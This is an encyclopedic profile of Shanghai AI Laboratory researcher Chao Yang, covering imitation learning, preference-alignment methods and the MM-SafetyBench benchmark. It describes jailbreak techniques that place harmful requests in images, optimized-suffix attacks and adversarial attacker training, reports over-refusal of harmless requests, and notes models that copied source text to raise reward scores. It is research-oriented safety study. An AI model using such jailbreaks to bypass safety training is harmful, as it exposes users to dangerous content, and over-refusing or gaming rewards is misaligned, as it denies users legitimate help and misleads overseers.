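# Chao Yang (杨超), AI safety researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory

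## From robot learning to AI safety: education, posts and collaborators

Chao Yang (杨超) is a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China. Yang trained in robotics, joined the laboratory in 2022 and now leads a group there that works on the safety of large AI models and on decision-making. Yang is best known for joint work on methods for steering language models towards what people prefer, the MM-SafetyBench safety test for models that read images, and the AI-45° Law. Yang and three colleagues proposed the law in 2024 as a principle that the safety of AI should improve at the same rate as its capability. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists 43 researchers called Chao Yang, and this one appears as *Chao Yang 0026*.

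A few terms recur throughout Yang's work. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It can converse and follow instructions by predicting one token after another. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model more likely to give a helpful answer than a harmful one, since its training text contains both. Alignment is the work of making the model behave as people intend, which includes refusing harmful requests.

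Much of that work uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. For example, an annotator might compare a model's two answers to a question about the safe dose of a painkiller and mark the one that warns about alcohol. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how well they meet a goal such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. Alternatively, they can leave the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and steer the output while the model is generating it, which researchers call inference-time alignment. Refusals learned in these ways can fail when a user tries a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should prevent, for instance by presenting the request as part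 of a story.

### Education and posts

Yang earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and information engineering from Sichuan University in 2015, according to Yang's curriculum vitae, and then spent seven years at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earning a master's degree in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science in 2022. Fuchun Sun supervised both Tsinghua degrees. Yang's homepage lists Huaping Liu as a second doctoral adviser.

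Yang's early research was largely about robot hands. The first paper listed on dblp, from 2016, describes a camera-based touch sensor, and a 2018 paper is about predicting whether a grasp will hold. Yang's CV also lists first place in the pick-and-place track of the 2016 manipulation competition at IROS, a large robotics conference, and in the competition's logistics track in 2019.

Yang did two internships during the doctorate. From August 2018 to June 2019, Yang worked on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and imitation learning under Wenbing Huang at Tencent AI Lab in Shenzhen. From December 2019 to June 2020, Yang worked under Deli Zhao at Xiaomi's AI lab in Beijing on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Between the internships, Yang visited Jianwei Zhang's group at the University of Hamburg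 in August and September 2019.

Yang became a postdoctoral researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory in April 2022, three months before the doctorate's end date on Yang's curriculum vitae. Yu Qiao supervised the fellowship, and Yang was already leading the safety and decision group as a postdoc. Yang has since become a research scientist but gives no date for the change.

Yang turned to safety research gradually after changing employers. In December 2022 Yang won a Shanghai postdoctoral award for research on "multi-modal perception and robotic skill learning". Yang's first preprint on dblp about training language models on human preferences dates from October 2023, and one on jailbreaking models through images followed a month later. In 2024 Yang was still co-authoring papers on robotic grasping and on writing code for robots.

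### Imitation without seeing the actions

*Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is the best example of the robotics period. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Yang is first author and shares equal credit with Xiaojian Ma and with Huang, the mentor from Tencent. Sun is the corresponding author, who answers for the paper and is often the senior researcher.

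A robot can learn a task by copying an expert. Usually the record of the expert includes both states, such as the positions of the limbs, and actions, the motor commands that moved them. This is called learning from demonstrations. A video contains only the states. It shows how a hand moves but not the forces in its joints, and many combinations of forces can produce the same movement. Learning from states alone is called learning from observations, and Yang and colleagues wanted to know exactly what difference the missing actions make.

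They started from GAIL, a 2016 method that trains a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. GAIL adjusts the policy until the imitator visits the same pairs of state $s$ and action $a$ as the expert, and equally often. Without actions, the obvious substitute is to match pairs of a state and the next state $s'$, which an existing variant called GAIfO does. Write $\rho_\pi$ for the frequencies of the imitator and $\rho_E$ for those of the expert, with later steps counting for less, and measure the distance between them by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The main theorem is then

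$$D_{KL}(\rho_\pi(a|s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(a|s,s')) = D_{KL}(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)) - D_{KL}(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')).$$

GAIL minimises the first term on the right, and GAIfO minimises the second. The left side is the difference between them, which Yang and colleagues call the inverse dynamics disagreement. It measures how differently the imitator and the expert choose actions given the same visible movement.

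The proof compares the imitator and the expert over triples of state, action and next state. The theorem assumes that both have the same body in the same surroundings, so a given state and action lead to each next state with the same probability for both. These probabilities cancel out, so the divergence over triples equals the divergence over state-action pairs. The divergence over triples is also the sum of two parts, one for the visible movement from state to next state and one for the action given that movement. Subtracting the movement part from both expressions gives the theorem.

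Because the gap can never be negative, an imitator that copies the expert's actions perfectly also copies its movements, but one that copies every movement may still act differently. This matters when the reward also depends on the actions, for example when it penalizes wasted effort. If only one action could have produced each movement, the gap is zero and the imitator loses nothing by not seeing the expert's actions.

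In other cases nobody can compute the gap directly, because that would require the expert's policy and a model of the robot's physics. Yang and colleagues proved an upper limit on it. Once the movements match, the gap is at most a constant minus the entropy of the imitator's state-action pairs, which measures how varied they are. Their method, IDDM, therefore matches movements as GAIfO does and adds a bonus for varied behaviour. Lowering the limit does not guarantee a smaller gap, so the evidence for IDDM is partly experimental. To estimate part of the bonus, they also assume that the next state and the action together determine the previous state. Ordinary determinism does not guarantee this, since two carts at different distances from a wall can receive the same push and end up in the same place.

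The experiments began with a toy grid in which an agent could reach the next square in several ways, by walking or jumping for example. With one available action, GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward. As the number of choices grew, so did GAIL's lead, and IDDM landed between the two, all of which fits the theorem. Yang and colleagues then ran six simulated control tasks. The three hardest involve a one-legged hopper, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", with these average scores:

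| Method | Sees the expert's actions? | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIfO | No | 1,021 | 3,955 | −1,415 |
| IDDM | No | 3,301 | 5,699 | 2,800 |
| GAIL | Yes | 3,250 | 6,279 | 5,509 |
| Expert | n/a | 3,646 | 5,989 | 5,747 |

On the hopper, IDDM recovered essentially all the performance lost by not having the actions. On the ant, it raised a negative score to about half of GAIL's. According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019), the reviewers agreed that the paper was good and technically sound. Their main complaint was that IDDM hardly improved on GAIL, but the summary's writer accepted the reply to it. The complaint does seem misplaced, since GAIL sees the actions and IDDM does not. A more serious limit is that IDDM assumes the learner and the demonstrator have the same body,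 which is not the case when a robot learns from a video of a person.

Little of this carries over directly to language models beyond the general framework. When a model generates text, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Comparing the text before and after a step shows which token was added, so text generation falls under the happy case and the gap that IDDM was built to narrow is zero. Developers who train a language model against a reward model also treat the language model as a policy, and they commonly use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to keep it close to the model they started from. But these are standard tools of reinforcement learning, and neither the homepage nor the curriculum vitae connects Yang's later methods to the 2019 paper.

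Yang also continued to work with some of his earlier collaborators after moving into AI safety. Yuanfu Wang was first author and Yang second author on a 2023 preprint about reinforcement learning from recorded data, and they later worked together on inference-time alignment.

### The laboratory and the collaborators

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020 at the city's annual World AI Conference as a "national-level new-type research institute", according to China University Jobs's *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*. It builds advanced models and studies their risks. Bowen Zhou, a former chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group, has headed it since July 2024, according to *Profile* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Zhou is also a chair professor at Tsinghua, and TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, a page with figures from August 2026, still lists him as the laboratory's director and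 chief scientist.

The laboratory also has a part in Chinese AI policy as a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The association does not test models itself, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credit the laboratory and two other members with substantial testing, though they add that its quality is sometimes unclear. The tests cover a range of outputs, including content the Chinese government objects to and advice on making dangerous chemicals. Students do some of the work at the laboratory. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students from three universities attacking well-known language models there with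 automated tools.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists its four authors, Yang, Chaochao Lu, Yingchun Wang and Bowen Zhou, at the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. The laboratory's safety researchers also use other names. One group calls itself AI45Lab and, on the page AI45Research, describes its aim as moving from "Make AI Safe" to "Make Safe AI", that is, building safety into a system from the start. AI Safety Center's *About us* page covers safety from the choice of uses to deployment. It is unclear how these units relate to Yang's centre.

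Yang's co-authors changed as Yang moved between posts. Sun is on all but one of the papers that dblp dates to 2021 or earlier. Yu Qiao, Yang's postdoctoral supervisor, is on 14 of the 18 distinct papers from 2024. Judging by their titles, twelve of the 18 concern language or multimodal models, and Qiao is on ten of those. One of the two exceptions is the AI-45° Law paper of December, the first on the dblp list that Yang wrote with Lu. Lu is on all seven papers from 2025, and Qiao is on none. The timing fits a move from Qiao's supervision into the safety centre, although the list is not quite complete. It lacks C-3PO, a paper on helping language models use retrieved documents, which Yang includes on a news page.

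Lu earned a doctorate in machine learning at Cambridge and was the laboratory's "Lead of Safe AI" in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. The contributor list of *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a report on a model the laboratory built to follow the AI-45° Law, lists Bowen Zhou as scientific director, Lu as overall technical lead, Wang and Jing Shao as co-leads, and Yang as manager of a sub-team. Shao had previously worked with Yang on preference training and on a survey of attacks and defences for language models.

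Zhanhui Zhou (not the director) is the most important collaborator on the content of the language-model papers. Zhou was first author of three of the 2024 papers, all on alignment or ways to undo it, and co-wrote five of the seven from 2025. Zhou studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Michigan, and began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2025 (Zhanhui Zhou, 2025).

Yang is seldom the first author. dblp lists Yang first on only four papers, including the 2019 imitation paper and the AI-45° Law. The curriculum vitae also lists Yang first on six others, as an equal contributor, though the published versions list a colleague first. It marks Yang as corresponding author of five papers from 2024. This is more informative about the safety work, because it suggests a senior role in projects that younger colleagues often led.

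Yang's public record consists of papers and personal pages, and the latest entry on the news page is from July 2025. In September 2026 the laboratory published another safety report, *Safin-1* (Ming Zhang, Kaisen Yang and colleagues, 2026), with Lu as project lead. Chao Yang is not among its 19 contributors, but this is only weak evidence of a departure, since a researcher can stay in a post without working on a given project.

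## Training and steering models towards human preferences

Three of the papers that Yang wrote with Zhanhui Zhou aim to reduce the computation that alignment requires. Tuning a language model against a reward model by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, and developers have to repeat it for every large model and every mix of preferences. The three papers avoid this in different ways, but all of them use the same mathematical idea, that the difference between a tuned language model and the version it started from can serve as a reward model. The idea comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

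### Direct preference optimization with several goals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ is the best model for a reward $r$, then for any prompt $x$ and answer $y$

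$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

We can't compute $Z(x)$ in practice because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The comparison then depends only on how much more likely tuning has made each answer.

DPO runs this formula backwards. Let $u_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ be the reward implied by the model in training, $y^+$ the answer that annotators preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected. Under the standard Bradley-Terry assumption, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is then

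$$-\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(y^+) - u_\theta(y^-)\big).$$

Training raises the probability of preferred answers more than that of rejected ones, relative to the starting model. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

However, a single set of preference pairs contains only one notion of "better". A detailed answer about picking locks may be more helpful than a vague one but also more dangerous, and people will weigh helpfulness and safety differently. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a reward model for each goal, adds up their scores with chosen weights, and tunes the language model on the total. Each new set of weights requires another run. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced these runs with a modified DPO loss called MODPO. Zhou and Jie Liu are equal first authors, and Yang and Wanli Ouyang are the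 corresponding authors.

Take two goals, with weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, and suppose we already have a safety reward model $r_{\text{safe}}$. The implied reward $u_\theta$ should equal the weighted total $w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{safe}}$, up to a constant. Solving for $r_{\text{help}}$ and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs only the helpfulness pairs:

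$$-\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w}\big[u_\theta(y^+) - u_\theta(y^-) - (1-w)\big(r_{\text{safe}}(y^+) - r_{\text{safe}}(y^-)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The term with $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the margin. If annotators found an answer more helpful but the safety model scores it far lower than the other answer, the margin is negative, and subtracting it makes the bracket positive before training starts. The loss on that pair is then already low, so training on it moves the model only slightly towards the less safe answer. If the more helpful answer is also the safer one, the pair moves the model towards it more strongly than usual. At $w = 1$ the margin disappears, leaving ordinary DPO. With more than two goals, the margin becomes a weighted sum over the other reward models. Zhou and colleagues proved that the loss has the same optimal solution as multi-objective reinforcement learning, and implementing it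 takes only two more lines of code than DPO.

Training one model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU-hours on a safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, and 9.4 compared with 34.0 on answering questions from a given text. The results on quality are also good, though less certain. On the safety task, where two public reward models stood in for human annotators, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those of reinforcement learning. It tended to do better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning easily leads a model to refuse, which is enough to make it harmless. MODPO also did better on question answering, but the scores came from the same reward models that had guided training, and some of the trained models learned to copy passages from the source text to avoid errors.

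No people judged the answers in any of these tests. When the team trained models on real human preferences, GPT-4 rated the answers for harmlessness. The older GPT-3.5 rated them for helpfulness, because rating how well an answer served a dangerous request violated GPT-4's content policy.

Later work has found problems with this family of methods. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) showed that DPO-based methods perform worse when goals conflict, so that one answer in a pair is better on one goal and worse on the other. It proposed generating new answers that do well on both goals and training on those, and said this approach could extend to MODPO. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) tested leading methods on artificial data with known optimal trade-offs, and the methods consistently fell short of them. MODPO's proof does not rule out such failures,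 because it assumes a perfectly trained model and accurate rewards. The method also assumes that people trade off their goals at a fixed rate, which would not be true of someone who refuses to accept certain dangers no matter how helpful the model is.

### Steering a large model with two small ones

MODPO still needs a training run for each weighting, and for the largest models even one run may be too expensive. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses two small models to steer a large model's output without changing the large model's weights. Zhou led the project and wrote the paper, and Zhixuan Liu was the other core contributor. The note on contributions credits the other four authors, including Yang, who is listed fifth, only with giving feedback.

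The small models are a tuned one, $\pi^*$, and the version of it before preference tuning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They score an answer, or the beginning of one, by the difference in log-probability:

$$s(y') = \log \pi^*(y'|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x).$$

This score is DPO's implied reward without the factor $\beta$. A preference reward normally arrives only when the answer is complete, but this score is available after every token, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the tuned model is optimal, the score of an unfinished answer tracks how much the text so far has improved the answer's likely final reward, which makes it reasonable to drop weak candidates early.

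The search has three settings: the number of candidates to keep ($W$), the number of continuations to try for each ($K$), and the length of a continuation in tokens ($L$). It runs as follows:

1. Start with $W$ empty answers to the prompt.
2. Have the large model write $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens for each, which gives $W \times K$ candidates.
3. Score every candidate from its beginning with the two small models.
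4. Keep the $W$ candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the candidates kept are complete, and return the best one.

Suppose a user asks how many painkillers it is safe to take, and the search uses $W = K = 2$. The large model writes four openings. All the numbers here are invented:

| Opening | Log-probability, tuned | Log-probability, untuned | Score |
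|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow the packet, and avoid alcohol..." | −14 | −18 | +4 |
| "That depends on your other medicines..." | −12 | −14 | +2 |
| "Most people take one or two..." | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| "As many as you need..." | −13 | −10 | −3 |

The third opening is the most probable under both small models, but it scores zero because tuning has not made it any more probable. The search keeps the first two openings. If the first opening's two continuations add +1 and −1, for totals of 5 and 3, and the second's add +4 and −1, for totals of 6 and 1, the search then keeps the candidates with totals of 6 and 5. The second opening now leads, which could not have happened if the search had kept only one candidate.

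The method uses the small models only to choose between texts that the large model has written, which keeps the answer close to what the large model would produce on its own. It needs only text from the large model, so it works when the models divide text into tokens differently, and even when the large model is available only through a company's API.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4-turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the win rate is corrected for its liking for long answers. Zhou and colleagues used two ready-made pairs of small models, Zephyr and Tulu. They also tried best-of-N, in which the large model writes N whole answers and the small models pick one. N was equal to $W \times K$, so that both methods drew the same number of samples. The win rates were as follows, in per cent:

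| Large model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The tuned small models had win rates of only 13.2% (Zephyr) and 9.5% (Tulu), so weak models did improve much stronger ones. But simple best-of-N accounts for a good part of the gain, and for most of it with GPT-3.5. The quality of the small pair also matters, though the stronger pair doesn't always help more. Zephyr was the better guide for three of these four models, while the weaker Tulu gave the largest gain on Llama-3-70B. The score depends on what tuning changed in the small model, so a pair can be useful even if its own answers are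 poor, but it will also pass on any flaws the tuning introduced.

The search also takes extra compute for every answer, whereas training a large model takes a lot of compute once. With $W = K = 2$, the large model generates four continuations for every one that a user might see, and both small models have to process all four. The search used $W = K = 4$ for the 8B model, which makes sixteen. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, not whether it refuses harmful ones, so these results are evidence about alignment mainly in the sense of pleasing users.

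### Two kinds of value function

A value function estimates the quality of a finished answer from a partial one. The log-probability difference is an implicit value function, because nobody trained it for that purpose. An explicit value function is a network trained to predict the final reward from each partial answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared the two and then combined them in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024). Zhixuan Liu and Zhou contributed equally, and Yang is the corresponding author.

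Integrated Value Guidance (IVG) uses the implicit function for single tokens. At each step it multiplies the large model's probability for each possible next token by a correction from the small models:

$$\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the large model, all the probabilities depend on the text so far, and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the guidance. If tuning has doubled the small model's probability for some word, then with $\beta = 1$ the word's weight in the large model also doubles. The explicit function scores chunks of text rather than single words. It replaces the log-probability difference for ranking continuations in the same chunk-by-chunk search as before.

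This division of labour came out of the experiments. The explicit function did better at ranking chunks, but using it to choose single tokens had little effect at best and badly damaged the answers of some models. The implicit function was more useful for single tokens, especially in a task that asked for positive film reviews, where changing "dislike" to "like" can be enough. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the Tulu pair as the implicit function, the win rates were:

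| Large model | Alone | Chunk search, implicit | Chunk search, explicit | Full IVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.0 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.9 | 18.6 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.5 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.6 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 |

The third column shows the results for Weak-to-Strong Search. The explicit function beats it on every model, but training the explicit function from a strong public reward model gave it an advantage. Liu and colleagues also ran a fairer test in which both functions came from the same 7B model, and the explicit function again won on all four models.

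The case for combining the two is weaker. Across both tests, full IVG beat chunk search with the explicit function in five of eight comparisons and lost in three. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, since Llama-2-70B-chat on its own scored 16.2% in the first paper and 16.9% in this one with the same sampling settings. The token-level half also takes more compute, because both small models must run at every token, and it works only if all the models share a vocabulary. Liu and colleagues concede that chunk search alone may be more efficient.

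They had no theory of why the two functions differ. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) partly explained the difference. They compared implicit and explicit reward models built from the same language model and the same data, and found that the implicit ones generalize worse, particularly to unfamiliar kinds of text, mainly because they rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens. This fits Liu's results well and counts against the original score in Weak-to-Strong Search.

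Later papers have kept Zhou's chunk-level search more than its original score, and they now use it mostly as a baseline for newer methods. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) all include the search with an ordinary reward model scoring the candidates. The 2026 paper generates 36 candidates per step. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) criticizes searches of this type for spending the same effort on every part of an answer, and instead varies the number of candidates from block to block.

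More search does not always help, either. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), a search guided by token-level rewards got rapidly worse as the number of candidates grew, unless the method also limited when it could branch. Zhou's search may not fail in the same way because, unlike that one, it draws whole chunks from a large model. Token-level guidance has also spread to models that take images as input. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies a large model's next-token probabilities by those of a small reward model, much as IVG does.

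### Training for safety in 2025

Two of Yang's 2025 papers with Chaochao Lu return to changing the model's weights, this time to improve refusals. One of them, *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presents a method that trains an attacker and a defender together. Yuanfu Wang is first author, and Yang is eighth of 16 authors and one of two corresponding authors. The attacker writes eight variants of a prompt, and each variant's score depends on how far it shifts the defender's probabilities from the safe answer towards the harmful one, minus a fraction $\alpha$ of the same quantity for the original model. DPO then trains the attacker to prefer its highest-scoring variant to its lowest-scoring one, and trains the defender to give the safe answer to the highest-scoring variant. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of plain harmful requests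 fell from 56.25% to 11.25%, and that of GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of tokens, fell from 67.50% to 41.25%. But the model's refusal rate for harmless requests that merely look dangerous also rose, from 20.00% to 40.89%. The headline result is that GPT-4o found the new model's answers less harmful than the original's 83.33% of the time. This result is fragile because it rests on 60 prompts and on the best of six values of $\alpha$, and the values on either side of it gave 71.67%, the same score as ordinary DPO.

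*SafeCoT*, a 2025 preprint by Jiachen Ma, Zhou and colleagues, with Yang as third of four authors, mainly addresses false refusals. It trains multimodal models to write a short reason before they refuse. The reason is either a fixed template that names the type of risk or a sentence generated by an 11-billion-parameter open model that has been told the type. The 2,030 unsafe training examples come mostly from MM-SafetyBench, a test that Yang helped build, and the team mixed them with an equal number of ordinary examples. The team then tested the models on questions that are harmless with one image and harmful with another. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision originally refused 12% of the harmful cases and accepted 99% of the harmless ones. Training on refusals without reasons made it refuse nearly everything. After training with generated reasons, it refused 66% of the harmful cases and accepted 74% of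 the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Another language model judged the answers, and the results depend heavily on the method of judging. A simple search for refusal phrases counted refusals in only 35% of the harmful cases, instead of 66%. With template reasons, training on 100 unsafe examples gave better accuracy than training on all 2,030 (69% against 59%), but only because the model accepted more harmless requests. It refused slightly fewer harmful ones.

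Models may get some of the benefit of reasoning without any training. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) had GPT-4o work through a structured series of steps before answering, and the share of harmful requests it accepted fell to 13–15%, from 28–29% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Another structured prompt in the same test raised the share to 38–46%, so the effect depends heavily on what the model reasons about.

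## Testing where safety training fails

Yang has also helped to measure where safety training fails, most notably with MM-SafetyBench, which tests whether images weaken a multimodal model's refusals. There was good reason to suspect that they do, because the training that adds image processing to open models typically includes no safety data. Developers of these models usually start with a finished language model, which may already have learned to refuse harmful requests, and connect it to a network that processes images.

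*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. Xin Liu and Yichen Zhu contributed equally, and Yang and Yunshi Lan are the corresponding authors. According to dblp, the first preprint was titled "Query-Relevant Images Jailbreak Large Multi-Modal Models", and the paper appeared in 2024 at ECCV, a computer-vision conference.

### How MM-SafetyBench works

The team began with a pilot on LLaVA-1.5, the leading open multimodal model at the time. They paired each of 300 harmful questions once with an unrelated image and once with a related one. With unrelated images, the model complied with only about 5.1% of the questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech. Related images raised the rates sharply. Liu and colleagues think that a related image activates the connection between vision and language, which lacks safety training, while an unrelated image leaves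 the language model to determine the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot measured only the model's answers, not its internal processing.

For the full benchmark, the team chose 13 scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, ranging from fraud and malware to legal advice. They used GPT-4 to write the questions, then discarded duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, which left 1,680. They then moved the sensitive part of each question out of the text and into an image. Each question got three images, one with a generated picture, one with written words, and one with both, for a total of 5,040 test items.

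GPT-4 also scored the answers. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The criteria depend on the scenario. In eight scenarios, an answer is unsafe if it contains harmful content. In the two political scenarios, an answer is unsafe unless the model declines the request. In the legal, financial and health scenarios, an answer is unsafe unless the model states that it is not qualified to advise and warns of the risks. Three engineers checked GPT-4's scoring and found it about as good as their own, though the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed.

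The differences between scenarios matter a great deal for the results. These are the average attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, in per cent:

| Input | Eight scenarios with harmful requests | Five on politics and professional advice | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no image | 11.4 | 88.4 | 41.0 |
| Generated picture | 16.1 | 92.2 | 45.4 |
| Written words | 55.2 | 97.6 | 71.5 |
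| Both | 55.6 | 98.6 | 72.1 |

The overall average understates the effect of the images. On plainly harmful requests, they made the model about five times as likely to comply. On politics and professional advice, the model nearly always failed even without them, often just by leaving out a disclaimer. The written words accounted for almost all of the images' effect, and adding a picture to them made little difference.

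However, the team both added an image and removed the sensitive term from the text, so some of the increase over the original question may come from the missing term. The pilot is better evidence about the effect of images alone, because the question stayed the same there.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models. MiniGPT-4 looked much safer than LLaVA. Its attack success rate on the eight harmful scenarios rose from under 1% without an image to 18% with both kinds of image. But a low rate can also mean that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Some models misread the words in the image, and others described the picture instead of answering. The team therefore also measured how often each model refused, and found none that combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate. On a tenth of the questions, attacks succeeded more often against a LLaVA built on a 7-billion-parameter language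 model than against one built on a 2.7-billion-parameter model (77% against 67%). The team argues that a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better, although the two language models differ in more than size.

The defence they propose is a simple instruction, placed before each question, that tells the model to refuse unsafe requests and explain why. This cut LLaVA's overall attack success rate from 72.1% to 17.1%, compared with 26.1% for MLLM-Protector, a separately trained filter. On the eight harmful scenarios, the rate fell from 56% to 5%. The instruction helped other models less, probably because they were worse at following instructions. The benchmark has no ordinary questions that a model should answer, so it can't test whether the instruction makes models refuse those too.

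### Does the text give the danger away?

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *VLSBench* that models can pass several multimodal safety benchmarks without looking at the images, which makes those benchmarks poor tests of multimodal safety. A safety classifier judged the items in four of the benchmarks with and without their images. In each, fewer than 1% of items looked harmful only with the image, and at most 5% did when GPT-4o was the judge. After a short round of training on text alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers at least 95% of the time on three of the four.

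MM-SafetyBench was not one of the four, and Hu and colleagues found that it suffers less from this leak. They trained models on about 3,000 examples, either text alone or text with images, and then tested them on it. With both kinds of image combined, the shares of safe answers were as follows, in per cent:

| Safety training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20.1 | 22.9 |
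| Text only | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Text and images | 90.9 | 93.3 |

Training with images clearly works better here, but this doesn't prove that the models have to understand the image. Hu's team point out that most of the questions share a stock phrase, "the image shows", which text-only training data lacks. The format may simply have been unfamiliar to the text-trained models. A model trained on the benchmark's own questions might also learn to refuse whenever those words appear. This may be a risk for SafeCoT, whose training data included many of these questions. Liu and colleagues had themselves warned that the benchmark might become less effective once developers trained on similar data.

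VLSBench, the replacement Hu's team built, pairs 2,241 harmless-looking questions with images that make them risky. GPT-4o answered only 21% of them safely, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95%.

Other researchers have criticized the coverage and scoring of multimodal benchmarks more generally. *SafeBench* (2024) aimed to improve the quality of the questions and the reliability of the scoring. It found widespread safety problems in 15 open models and 6 commercial ones, whereas MM-SafetyBench had left out commercial models. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) object to scoring on a single dimension, and they also label how severe each harm is and how well each part of the input hides it. *USB* (2026) adds the missing harmless questions, and it found that the 22 models tested still struggle to resist harmful requests without refusing innocent ones.

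### Have current models solved it?

Current models have probably solved MM-SafetyBench in its simple form, but not the wider weakness it exposed. In Hu's results, a small model had already reached 93% in 2024 with modest extra training. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), which presents a training method, still uses the benchmark but classes it among tests with explicit rather than implicit dangers. FigStep, a similar test that puts written requests into images, provides indirect evidence. In *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL-8B failed on only 3–4% of FigStep's items without any added defence, but on about 30% of items in a harder test of the same general kind.

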